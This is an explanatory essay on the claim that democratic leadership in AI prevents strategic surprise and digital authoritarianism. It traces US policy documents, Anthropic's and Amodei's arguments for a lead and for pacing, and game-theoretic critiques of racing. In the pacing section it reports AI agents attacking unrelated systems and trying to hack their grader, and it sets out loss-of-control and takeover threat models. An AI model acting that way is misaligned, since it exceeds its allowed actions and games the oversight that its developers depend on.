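# The argument that leading in AI prevents strategic surprise and digital authoritarianism

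## The claim, where it comes from and what its terms mean

Many governments and AI companies hold that democracies, above all the United States, must stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence (AI). The fullest official statement of the reasons is the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), which President Joe Biden signed on 24 October 2024. According to section 3(a), American leadership makes useful security applications possible, brings economic growth and helps the United States in "avoiding strategic surprise". The section says leadership also benefits the rest of the world by allowing "like-minded entities" to work together to reduce misuse and accidents, "prevent the unchecked spread of digital authoritarianism" and put vital research first.

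People cite growth and military usefulness as reasons to lead in almost any technology. The remaining claims are more specific to AI and easier to dispute: that the leading country avoids being surprised by its rivals, that its lead lets like-minded countries work together to reduce misuse and accidents, and that the same lead limits the spread of digital repression. The wording is fairly careful. In section 3(a), American leadership puts like-minded "entities" (a word broad enough to include companies and research institutes as well as states) in a position to stop authoritarianism, but does not stop it by itself. The phrase "unchecked spread" also implies that some spread will happen anyway.

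The memorandum gives no reason to believe any of this. Elsewhere it warns that giving up the American edge would "erode safety, human rights, and democratic norms worldwide", but this only restates the claim in reverse. The closest it comes to an argument is an appeal to history. It says that in many technologies the United States led in tests, standards and norms as well as in the technology itself, and it cites the regimes against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the governance of the internet. These precedents suggest that a leading country can set rules, but they don't show that it will choose to or that its rivals will go along.

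The memorandum's practical orders do suggest a mechanism. Biden's White House told the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Commerce, to seek voluntary tests of at least two of the most advanced models before their release, to check, among other things, whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. A government can arrange such tests most easily with companies on its own soil, so it presumably helps if those companies build the best models. But this is an inference from the orders that section 3(a) does not make. The memorandum also does not treat being ahead as enough, since it measures success by American leadership in "developing effective global norms" as well as by the preeminence of American technology.

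The public text also never names China. It refers to "strategic competitors", and a classified annex deals with adversaries' use of AI.

### Ahead in what?

Section 3(a) refers to leadership without specifying in what or by how much. A country can lead in at least four things, and can be ahead in one while behind in another.

A lead in AI is usually measured by the capability of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. In 2024 the White House defined these models by their scores on "widely accepted publicly available benchmarks" (standard sets of test tasks) or similar assessments. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's best models several months or more behind the American ones.

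Compute is the computing power that developers need to train and run models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. A government can directly restrict its rivals' access to compute through export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. Chinese laboratories are short of compute, partly because of these controls and partly, as Brookings notes, because they have less capital.

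A country can also lead in adoption, meaning how far its firms, public services and armed forces use AI. President Donald Trump's administration emphasised adoption in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), the bottleneck is often the "limited and slow adoption" of models rather than their supply, especially in large, established organisations. China's national programmes also aim to increase adoption, and Brookings describes them as efforts to put AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government services.

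The remaining kind of lead is in exports, meaning how much of the world uses a country's AI. Trump's officials want to sell allies the whole "stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards. Their reasoning, according to the copy in AGORA, is that countries that cannot buy American AI will turn to America's rivals.

These leads can conflict. Every advanced chip sold abroad adds to American exports but reduces the American share of compute. US policy on how to balance the two has changed. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, annotated the plan in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Janet Egan, one of the annotators, recalls that Biden relied heavily on chip controls. In January 2025 his administration proposed global rules on access to compute, and allies objected. Trump withdrew the rules and set out to promote American technology overseas.

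Open-weight models make it harder to tell who leads. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. A developer who releases one gives up most control over its use but may win users around the world without selling anything. In the same month that the White House declared America the leader in models, Caleb Withers wrote in CNAS's annotations that Chinese open-weight models were beating American ones in both capability and usage. Both statements could be true, since the strongest American models were closed.

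The capabilities behind a lead can also spread to rivals. The cheapest way to copy them is distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, which doesn't require stealing any files. In 2024, Biden's White House worried mainly about espionage and the theft of "critical technical artifacts", chiefly the parameters of trained models. Two years later, Trump's officials listed "malicious distillation attacks" among the threats to American AI.

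A single figure for "the American lead" therefore cannot settle all the claims in section 3(a). Capability matters most for the claim about surprise. The claim about authoritarianism seems to depend more on exports, because a foreign police force chooses among the systems on offer, and a few months' advantage on a benchmark may not affect its choice. Reducing misuse and accidents requires both capability and a willingness to give up some of the lead for safety.

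### The terms that the memorandum leaves undefined

NSM-25 defines frontier models, open-weight models and AI safety. Its definition of safety suggests that "misuse" roughly means harm from people who use AI for bad ends, and "accidents" roughly means harm from systems that fail or act in ways nobody intended. It does not define strategic surprise or digital authoritarianism.

Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, offer one for the first of these. A strategic technological surprise, for them, is a development that manages to "significantly and unexpectedly invalidate core planning assumptions, alter a strategic domain" and so force a major response. They reached it by way of older military cases, from which they drew four criteria:

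- **The perpetrator.** Who gains the capability can make it strategic. A rival's gaining it may count even if the United States had it first.
- **The surprised party.** This has to be a decision maker responsible for the policy in question. Such a person can be surprised in spite of warnings.
- **The disruption.** It has to be deep and widespread in at least one domain.
- **The response.** The event has to warrant a major response or change of policy.

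Langan Riekhof and Lin acknowledge that the last criterion involves some choice, since policymakers partly decide by their reaction whether a surprise was strategic. They also loosen the first criterion for technology. A new technology can upset a state's plans without anyone intending it, and the upset may come from the invention itself, its timing, an unforeseen use or the speed of its spread.

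Their main recent example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It shocked American policymakers, who had assumed that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale, but not most AI researchers, because they had followed the Chinese publications. Surprise, on this definition, therefore depends on what officials expect. Being ahead prevents it only if it makes those expectations more accurate, and NSM-25 contains no account of how it would.

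The Action Plan comes closer to describing a mechanism. In AGORA's copy, it says that because America leads in capability, the dangers in American frontier models are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". Officials who study the best American models therefore learn early what rivals will be able to do. This mechanism is real but limited, because it covers only the abilities that rivals reach by following the same path.

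Digital authoritarianism is the more contested term. It commonly means a government's use of digital technology to watch, censor and repress people, together with the export of the means to do so. *Digital Authoritarianism*, a chapter on Stanford's website, uses China and Russia as examples and gives the idea three pillars: control of information, mass surveillance and an internet cut off from the rest of the world. It adds that such practices are not confined to authoritarian regimes. *Defining Digital Authoritarianism* (2024), an article in *Philosophy and Technology*, argues that the standard definitions are untenable as general definitions because they all presuppose a repressive agent who deliberately exploits technology for authoritarian ends.

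This disagreement over the definition matters for section 3(a). If digital authoritarianism is something authoritarian states do, a market lead for democratic suppliers looks like a remedy almost by definition. If it is a set of practices any government can adopt, a supplier's nationality is much less informative, and one has to examine what the supplier sells and to whom.

NSM-25 doesn't define "like-minded" either. In official American usage, it refers to allies and partners that the US government considers to share democratic values and security interests. They may not think they benefit from an American lead. Vivek Chilukuri, another of the CNAS annotators, points to a tension between publicly calling for "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology, when foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud providers.

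### From Sputnik to the 2026 memorandum

The idea that a country can avoid technological surprise by leading is much older than modern AI. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and on 7 February 1958 the United States set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. According to Van Atta's *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery*, Sputnik was not especially significant as engineering in retrospect, and its importance lay in its psychological effect. DARPA quotes Lyndon Johnson, then Senate majority leader, on the "profound shock" of realising that another nation might achieve technological superiority. The agency later described its founding purpose, on a page now archived, as a commitment that America would be "the initiator and not the victim of strategic technological surprises".

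The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan body of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security officials, applied the idea to AI in its *Final Report* of 2021. Its members wrote in the executive summary that the contest was "not like the space race to the moon", and that AI was not a single breakthrough. They still wanted a lead, and in microelectronics they called for one of at least two generations over potential adversaries.

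Their reason for wanting it was political as much as technical. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, called the AI competition "also a values competition." They described China's use of AI for surveillance and repression, at home and increasingly abroad, as a chilling precedent. *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the ninth chapter of NSCAI's report, says more bluntly that China's companies, researchers and investors would raise no security concern if not for the single-party authoritarian regime that governs them and threatens American interests. But the chapter also recommends a regular high-level dialogue with China on emerging technologies and warns that cutting all ties would be costly.

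The commissioners also warned plainly that the gap was closing quickly and that China had a reasonable chance of overtaking the United States within a decade. DeepSeek's model still came as a shock four years later, which fits the point that officials can be surprised by things they have read about.

NSM-25 put much of the commission's thinking into a presidential directive. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) then changed the tone. In its epigraph, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and its introduction promises victory "just like we won the space race", a comparison the commission had rejected. According to an Atlantic Council commentary, policy on building infrastructure and outcompeting foreign adversaries was more continuous from Trump's first term through Biden's to the plan than it first appears, and the main break was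 in governance and guardrails.

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds and replaces NSM-25. The aims are now "technical overmatch" against adversaries and competitors, and a "decisive and enduring AI advantage". The memorandum does not contain the terms "strategic surprise", "digital authoritarianism" or "like-minded". The table traces each of the three claims through the successive documents.

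| | NSM-25, 2024 | AI Action Plan, 2025 | NSPM-11, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic surprise | A lead avoids it | American models give a preview of what rivals will have; agencies collect intelligence on foreign frontier projects | No claim about a lead; intelligence agencies are to give priority to foreign AI |
| Misuse and accidents | Like-minded entities reduce them together | Government tests of American and foreign models; work with allies on biosecurity screening | Agencies must keep their own systems reliable and controllable |
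| Digital authoritarianism | Like-minded entities prevent its unchecked spread | Diplomats counter authoritarian influence on standards; exports keep allies off rivals' technology | No claim about its spread; American agencies may not use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance |

Of the three, the concern with surprise has survived best, though in altered form. Trump's White House orders the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten the United States. This is meant to avoid surprise by watching rivals, which would make sense for a country in second place too. The joint work on misuse and accidents has shrunk to quality control over the government's own systems. Biden had wanted to develop AI and write international norms with allies, but they now appear in a single provision, under which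 the State Department may share the intelligence agencies' findings with them. On authoritarianism, the drafters say that America's competitors use AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties, but they do not say that an American lead would restrain anyone abroad. The ban on censorship and unlawful surveillance binds only American agencies, and EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) regards such assurances as lip service.

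The kind of lead sought has also changed. NSM-25 was largely about developing AI, and the Action Plan gave a great deal of space to exporting it. NSPM-11 is about adoption by the military and intelligence agencies. It gives agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly get the newest models from several suppliers. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first.

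None of this refutes the 2024 claims. In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the fact sheet that accompanied the signing, White House officials complained that NSM-25 had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single vendors, but they did not dispute what Biden's drafters had said a lead would do. NSPM-11 also covers only the national security agencies, and the same fact sheet lists the Action Plan as part of current policy. The older argument now appears in official American policy in the plan's passages on previewing rivals' capabilities, on like-minded nations and on countering authoritarian influence.

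## The case that democracies must hold the lead

The official documents claim many benefits from American leadership but offer little argument for them. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has argued the case at length. Its policy paper *2028* (14 May 2026) gives reasons for keeping China's Communist Party behind and sets the desired lead at 12 to 24 months in the capability of frontier models. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued parts of the same case in essays and interviews.

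### Anthropic's argument, step by step

Anthropic holds that the political systems in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the norms for developing and using it, and that these norms will help decide whether the technology is safe and whose interests it serves. Biden's White House said much the same, but Anthropic adds that the country with the best AI is a more attractive partner, and that its partners strengthen its lead by enlarging both the market for its AI and the group of states that sets standards. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a coalition whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries, defend each other and reject AI-powered repression. Less like-minded countries could join by meeting its standards. On this account, a lead shapes rules mainly because other countries want something that only the leaders can supply, so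 it is important that nobody else offers a cheaper substitute.

Authoritarian rulers have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited their reach. Powerful AI may remove that limit. Anthropic's main example is Xinjiang, in western China, where security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring. The company expects frontier AI to make such systems cheaper and more pervasive. Amodei adds that trained soldiers are more likely than a fully automated drone army to object to an illegal order.

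This is the part of the case most peculiar to AI, and I think it is easy to draw too much from it.

That danger arises under any government that has powerful AI, whether or not it was first. A Chinese state two years behind would still get the same means of repression, so a lead helps only if democracies use those two years to achieve something that lasts. Amodei accepts that democracies could abuse the technology too, and wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop the government from buying citizens' data in bulk.

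Anthropic also expects AI capability to turn quickly into military and cyber power. A regime that controls a model with a new ability in targeting or finding software flaws could field it "in weeks, not years". The People's Liberation Army, China's military, already buys commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic's best example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Selected partners got access in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

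The Firefox case is good evidence that a few months' head start matters in cybersecurity, because defenders can repair their software before attackers have the same tool. It is weaker evidence about war in general. In *The Race to What?*, a critical reply to Amodei, Bauschard (2026) points out that drones also need minerals, factories, trained engineers and supply chains, which a better model does not produce in weeks.

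Proponents also argue that if Chinese models are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories publish fewer safety tests and often release capable models as open weights, from which users can strip the safeguards. A wide American lead would relieve the pressure from China but not the pressure American companies put on each other.

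The remaining step concerns diplomacy. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and says the prospects are best when the United States has a large advantage in capability, because that gives it leverage. The company offers no precedent for this. In an earlier interview, in February 2025, on *ChinaTalk*, a podcast on China and technology (Schneider, 2025), Amodei was fairly sceptical about cooperation but thought that a truly convincing demonstration of danger might change matters. Shared fear of that danger is a separate reason to negotiate from an American lead, and a country can have either without the other.

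Anthropic argues that holding the lead is urgent because the benefits of compute compound. More chips allow more experiments, experiments lead to better algorithms, and better models then do more of the research that produces their successors. The company says that Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of American ones by getting around the export controls, both by using restricted chips smuggled into China or rented in data centres abroad and by distilling American models. Anthropic therefore wants the government to close the gaps in the controls, make clear in law that distilling American models in this way is illegal, and promote exports of American AI. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the Senate, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up.

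Nvidia, the main American maker of AI chips, replies that every chip withheld from China creates a customer for its Chinese rival Huawei. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei conceded that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030. His case for controls therefore depends on powerful AI arriving soon, and Nvidia's argument is stronger if it takes until 2040.

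### Two versions of 2028

In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, officials have tightened the controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the gap still growing. When an American laboratory makes a leap comparable to Mythos Preview in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use this "breathing room" to write the rules and repair their networks. Chinese AI companies find few customers outside a small group of autocracies. The most talented researchers keep moving to where the best models are, and Washington has leverage when it wants Beijing's cooperation on AI governance or trade.

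In the other scenario, officials have left the gaps open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster, in both its economy and its armed forces. Its military hackers have gained further access to infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across much of the world, especially in poorer markets. They use older chips and second-rate models that are cheap and good enough. Beijing gains influence over the countries that depend on them.

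The bad outcome in the second scenario is near parity, not a Chinese victory. The capability gap looks a lot like the one in 2026, when, by Anthropic's estimate, American models were at least several months ahead. The scenario is frightening mostly because of what the models can do by 2028 and how widely China has deployed them. This fits Anthropic's view that countries compete on four fronts (model intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience) and that a country can lose its advantage in intelligence through weaker adoption and distribution.

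The two scenarios also leave out important possibilities. In the good scenario, the American systems work as intended, and China responds to its growing disadvantage with nothing worse than renewed effort. Neither scenario includes an agreement between the two governments to slow down, or an American company losing control of a model while well ahead. Readers who think these outcomes likely will not find the choice between the two scenarios very informative.

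Anthropic dislikes the word "race" for this competition because it suggests a finish line where one side wins. People's views on what a leader should do with its lead depend largely on whether they think there is such a line.

### Keeping the lead at full speed

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known argument that the AI race has something like a finish line. His essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted that AI systems would soon be able to do the work of AI researchers. Companies could then run vast numbers of them at once and fit perhaps a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. This process is called recursive self-improvement, because AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. A country that entered it a few months ahead might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority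 to dominate all others. Aschenbrenner compared a lead of a year or two to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a technologically superior coalition destroyed Iraq's army with few losses of its own. He wanted AI labs to guard their secrets far better, and he expected the US government to take charge of AI development.

He only partly fits the full-speed camp, because he also thought the United States could "cash in" some of a healthy lead to get safety right. He feared a narrow lead because it would remove that option.

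In its November 2024 annual report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended first that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant systems at least as good as people at every cognitive task. It proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest priority in defence procurement for the supplies needed. It attached no safety measures to the recommendation. The original Manhattan Project gave the United States a nuclear monopoly for only four years, which makes the comparison less encouraging.

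By September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, the need for democracies to hold the lead had become the main argument against them. Marc Thiessen, a columnist at the Washington Post, quoted Chris Brose, an executive at the defence company Anduril, as saying that America might never regain the lead if it lost it. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump, who had been posting that week about who would win. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment, noted that Trump had shown no interest in helping the companies slow down.

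Anthropic's steps alone don't justify developing AI at full speed. Advocates of full speed must also assume that a lost lead stays lost, and explain why this has not been true so far, given that Chinese laboratories have narrowed a wide gap to months. Aschenbrenner would answer that a lost lead can be recovered until AI research is automated, and perhaps not afterwards. This makes the claim coherent, but it also makes past races poor evidence for it. Advocates must also assume that China is willing and able to take the lead if the United States eases off, and that either safety work can keep up with development at top speed or losing to China would be worse than an accident with American AI. The commission argued for neither alternative in its recommendation. And if recursive self-improvement is what makes a lead permanent, a company is also most likely to lose control of what it is building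 at that stage.

### Spending part of the lead on safety

Amodei accepts nearly all of the premises about China but reaches a different conclusion. In the ChinaTalk interview, he worried that two evenly matched countries would both push ahead because neither could risk stopping. If the United States were two years ahead, for example, it might spend six months making its own systems safe and still be in front. He said a country could gain such a lead by accelerating or by holding its rival back, but that accelerating uses up the time it wants for caution. He therefore preferred export controls, though he allowed that the whole approach might prove futile.

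In early 2025 Amodei still thought the arguments for danger were far too weak to make two superpowers pause. By September 2026 he had changed his mind about the pace of AI development, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of this kind could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

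He also explained how companies would use more time. In 2023, he argued, models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), and slowing down to study them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 could cheat and deceive, so researchers could learn more from studying them. In his view, an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

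His plan for pacing, which means developing frontier models more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up, has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
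3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The steps need not come in strict order, but China limits how far democracies can go without the third. As Bauschard reports, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Beyond that, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei agrees with Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He expects these projects to run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent and, if those risks do not materialize, to be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard objects that Amodei treats AI as uncontrollable when he writes about safety and as an obedient weapon when he writes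 about China. This objection is a little unfair, since the passage covers both possibilities, but Amodei does not say how likely each is.

A slowdown can use up only as much time as the lead provides, and the margin is small. In 2025 Amodei imagined using 6 months of a 24-month lead. By Anthropic's estimate, the actual lead in May 2026 was at least several months, and the extra year or two he hoped for in September would use up more than that. So either the lead has to grow first or China has to slow down as well, which is presumably why he asks for a slowdown and tougher measures against China in the same essay. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator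 quoted in the article, objected that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the gap. The objection has some force. Anthropic would have to reply that leverage will get Beijing to negotiate, which is the step of its argument with the least evidence.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, keeps the same position. He rejects stopping or pausing altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he restates the third step as coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He welcomes a new hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. He also notes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators, so Trump's government evidently does not oppose every precaution. Mowshowitz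 (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei answers the worry about China catching up by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The essay backs three bills on chips, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

Most of the essay is about American law. Amodei proposes risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and government power to hold back dangerous models. The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next models by at least six weeks, and is moving more than 100 additional staff into safety and security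 work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

That remark, however, is about Anthropic's lead over other American companies. If Anthropic alone waits, it loses some of its advantage over OpenAI and Google, but the American lead over China stays about the same as long as one of them keeps going. The national lead shrinks only if the whole American industry slows down. Such a slowdown requires all the leading companies to take part, and Leicht and Singer pointed out that not all of them had agreed and that a single defector would leave the risk almost as great. They also noted that the companies had no shared definition of "paced" development and that the methods for verifying it were still immature.

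The pacing case therefore needs premises that the full-speed case does not. Officials have to know roughly how long the lead is, or they cannot tell when they have used it up. The extra months have to produce real progress in safety. And the lead must not shrink through theft or distillation while American developers wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that the months would be enough. He thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is nowhere near that long. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could "without losing to China". That fallback is close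 to Amodei's rule, so the two differ mainly on whether to try for an agreement before or after using up the lead.

### The commercial interests involved

Nearly everyone who makes these arguments has a stake in them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that when Amodei proposed slowing the AI race, Anthropic was winning it and was preparing to sell shares to the public with talk of a $30 trillion market. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the second essay came out less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. A rule that slows every company equally would tend to preserve their current ranking, with Anthropic near the top.

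Anthropic's proposals on China are even more convenient for its business. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing whom Stan cites, points out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Chip controls make those models worse, and a ban on distillation protects Anthropic's own models. But the company also turned away paying customers in September 2025, when, according to Chhabra, it barred firms majority-owned by Chinese entities from using its models anywhere in the world. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell chips to China. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei on China and open models all year.

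The advocates of full speed have interests too. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm that bets on AI. Brose's company, Anduril, sells autonomous weapons to the Pentagon. The contracts the commission proposed would go to AI and data-centre companies. One of its members at the time, Jacob Helberg, also advised the head of Palantir, which supplies AI software to the armed forces.

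## The case that racing is the greater danger

Some critics accept most of what advocates of an AI lead believe about the power of AI, but still think that racing for that lead is a mistake. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing would harm the national interests of every major power, including the winner. They use "AGI Racing" for the view that a government, usually the American one, should make reaching AGI first its main aim in AI, which would mean avoiding anything that slowed its own developers and trying to slow its rivals. They count Amodei among the advocates of this view. That no longer fits him well, though he still shares most of its assumptions.

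There are four of these assumptions:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while rivals do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other power is already racing or is likely to start.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first grant all of these assumptions for the sake of argument. They later question whether the advantage would be decisive and whether anyone else is racing.

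### What a race puts at risk

They call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, and they describe five ways in which AI could cause one:

- AI systems with goals at odds with human ones take power from people.
- A person or group uses obedient AGI to dominate the world.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid advances disrupt one part of society after another until the failures add up to a collapse that nobody can reverse.
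- People hand more and more decisions to AI because their competitors do, until nobody is in control, even though each system does what its user wants.

These dangers rest on largely different assumptions, so finding an AI takeover far-fetched is not a reason to dismiss the others. Solving alignment would remove only the danger of a takeover by misaligned systems. It would not stop a dictator from using aligned AI or reassure a country that feared being dominated. Those problems require laws, treaties and institutional changes, and a race leaves less time to make them.

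Advocates of racing can reasonably reply that if stronger models teach researchers more about alignment, as Amodei argues, faster development also speeds up safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of models is replaced in half the time. Researchers then have half as long to study each generation or use it for safety work, so they reach each new level of capability knowing less than they would have without a race. Money raised for a race might make up some of the loss by paying for more safety researchers, but the two philosophers expect competition to shift people and compute towards capability instead. They add that much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use if a developer won't stop when a model fails one.

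### The payoff tables

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first set out the advocates' reasoning for racing as a game between two powers. If both hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. The numbers only rank the outcomes.

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore A's better choice whatever B does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so in this prisoner's dilemma both race and get 2, although both could have had 3 by holding back.

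Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change the payoffs one at a time:

| Version of the game | Both hold back | Races alone | Holds back alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 3 each | 4 | 0 | 2 each | Race, whatever the rival does |
| A two-sided race is more dangerous | 3 each | 4 | 0 | 1 each | Race, whatever the rival does |
| Winning is also less decisive | 3 each | 3 | 0 | 1 each | Racing is never worse and sometimes better |
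| Restraint also brings added benefits | 5 each | 3 | 0 | 1 each | Do what the rival does |

Making the race more dangerous doesn't change what each side should do. Racing still beats holding back, by 4 to 3 if the rival holds back and by 1 to 0 if the rival races. The added danger only worsens the result when both race. If the winner might not be able to dominate everyone else, the lone racer's payoff falls to 3. A government that is sure its rival will hold back is then indifferent between racing and holding back, but one with any doubt should still race.

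The advice changes only when the payoff for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5, an increase that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify by the benefits of cooperation and deterrence. A now does best by doing what B does, since holding back yields 5 rather than 3 if B holds back, and racing yields 1 rather than 0 if B races. This is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Holding back has the higher expected payoff if A thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will do the same.

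The case for restraint therefore depends on assuming that cooperation is worth a lot, which an advocate of racing is likely to doubt. But the tables are also somewhat biased toward racing. They reduce payoffs to account for danger only when both sides race, although a single reckless developer could lose control of its AI too. If that risk brought the lone racer's payoff below 3, mutual restraint would be stable without any added benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also mention in a footnote, but set aside, that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If a two-sided race were worse than losing, a government would do better to hold back even against a rival that was certain to race.

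*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which the size of the lead matters. Dung is a co-author, so this is not an independent source. The prize is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly every cognitive task. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of it. A state that pauses avoids this risk but gives up some speed. The best choice for each state depends mainly on how bad losing control would be compared with how good winning safely would be.

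If two states are level in a winner-takes-all contest and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas imply that both race when losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and about 9 times, they face a trust dilemma. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does. If one state instead has a lead slightly larger than the other can make up by racing, the leader pauses whatever its rival does once the ratio passes about 1.4, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard keeps racing until the ratio reaches about 3.6, after which both pause without having to trust each other.

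This partly supports Amodei's view that a leader has room to be cautious. But if governments fear a loss of control only moderately, a lead makes a joint pause harder to reach, since the country behind sees a chance to gain ground while the leader waits. The model treats the contest as a single move, so neither state can respond to the other or build trust, and it assumes that the harm from losing control is known. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see this harm as large. Most of their evidence, such as the first AI safety summits and the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, predates Trump's plan to win the race.

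### One side cannot choose the other's move

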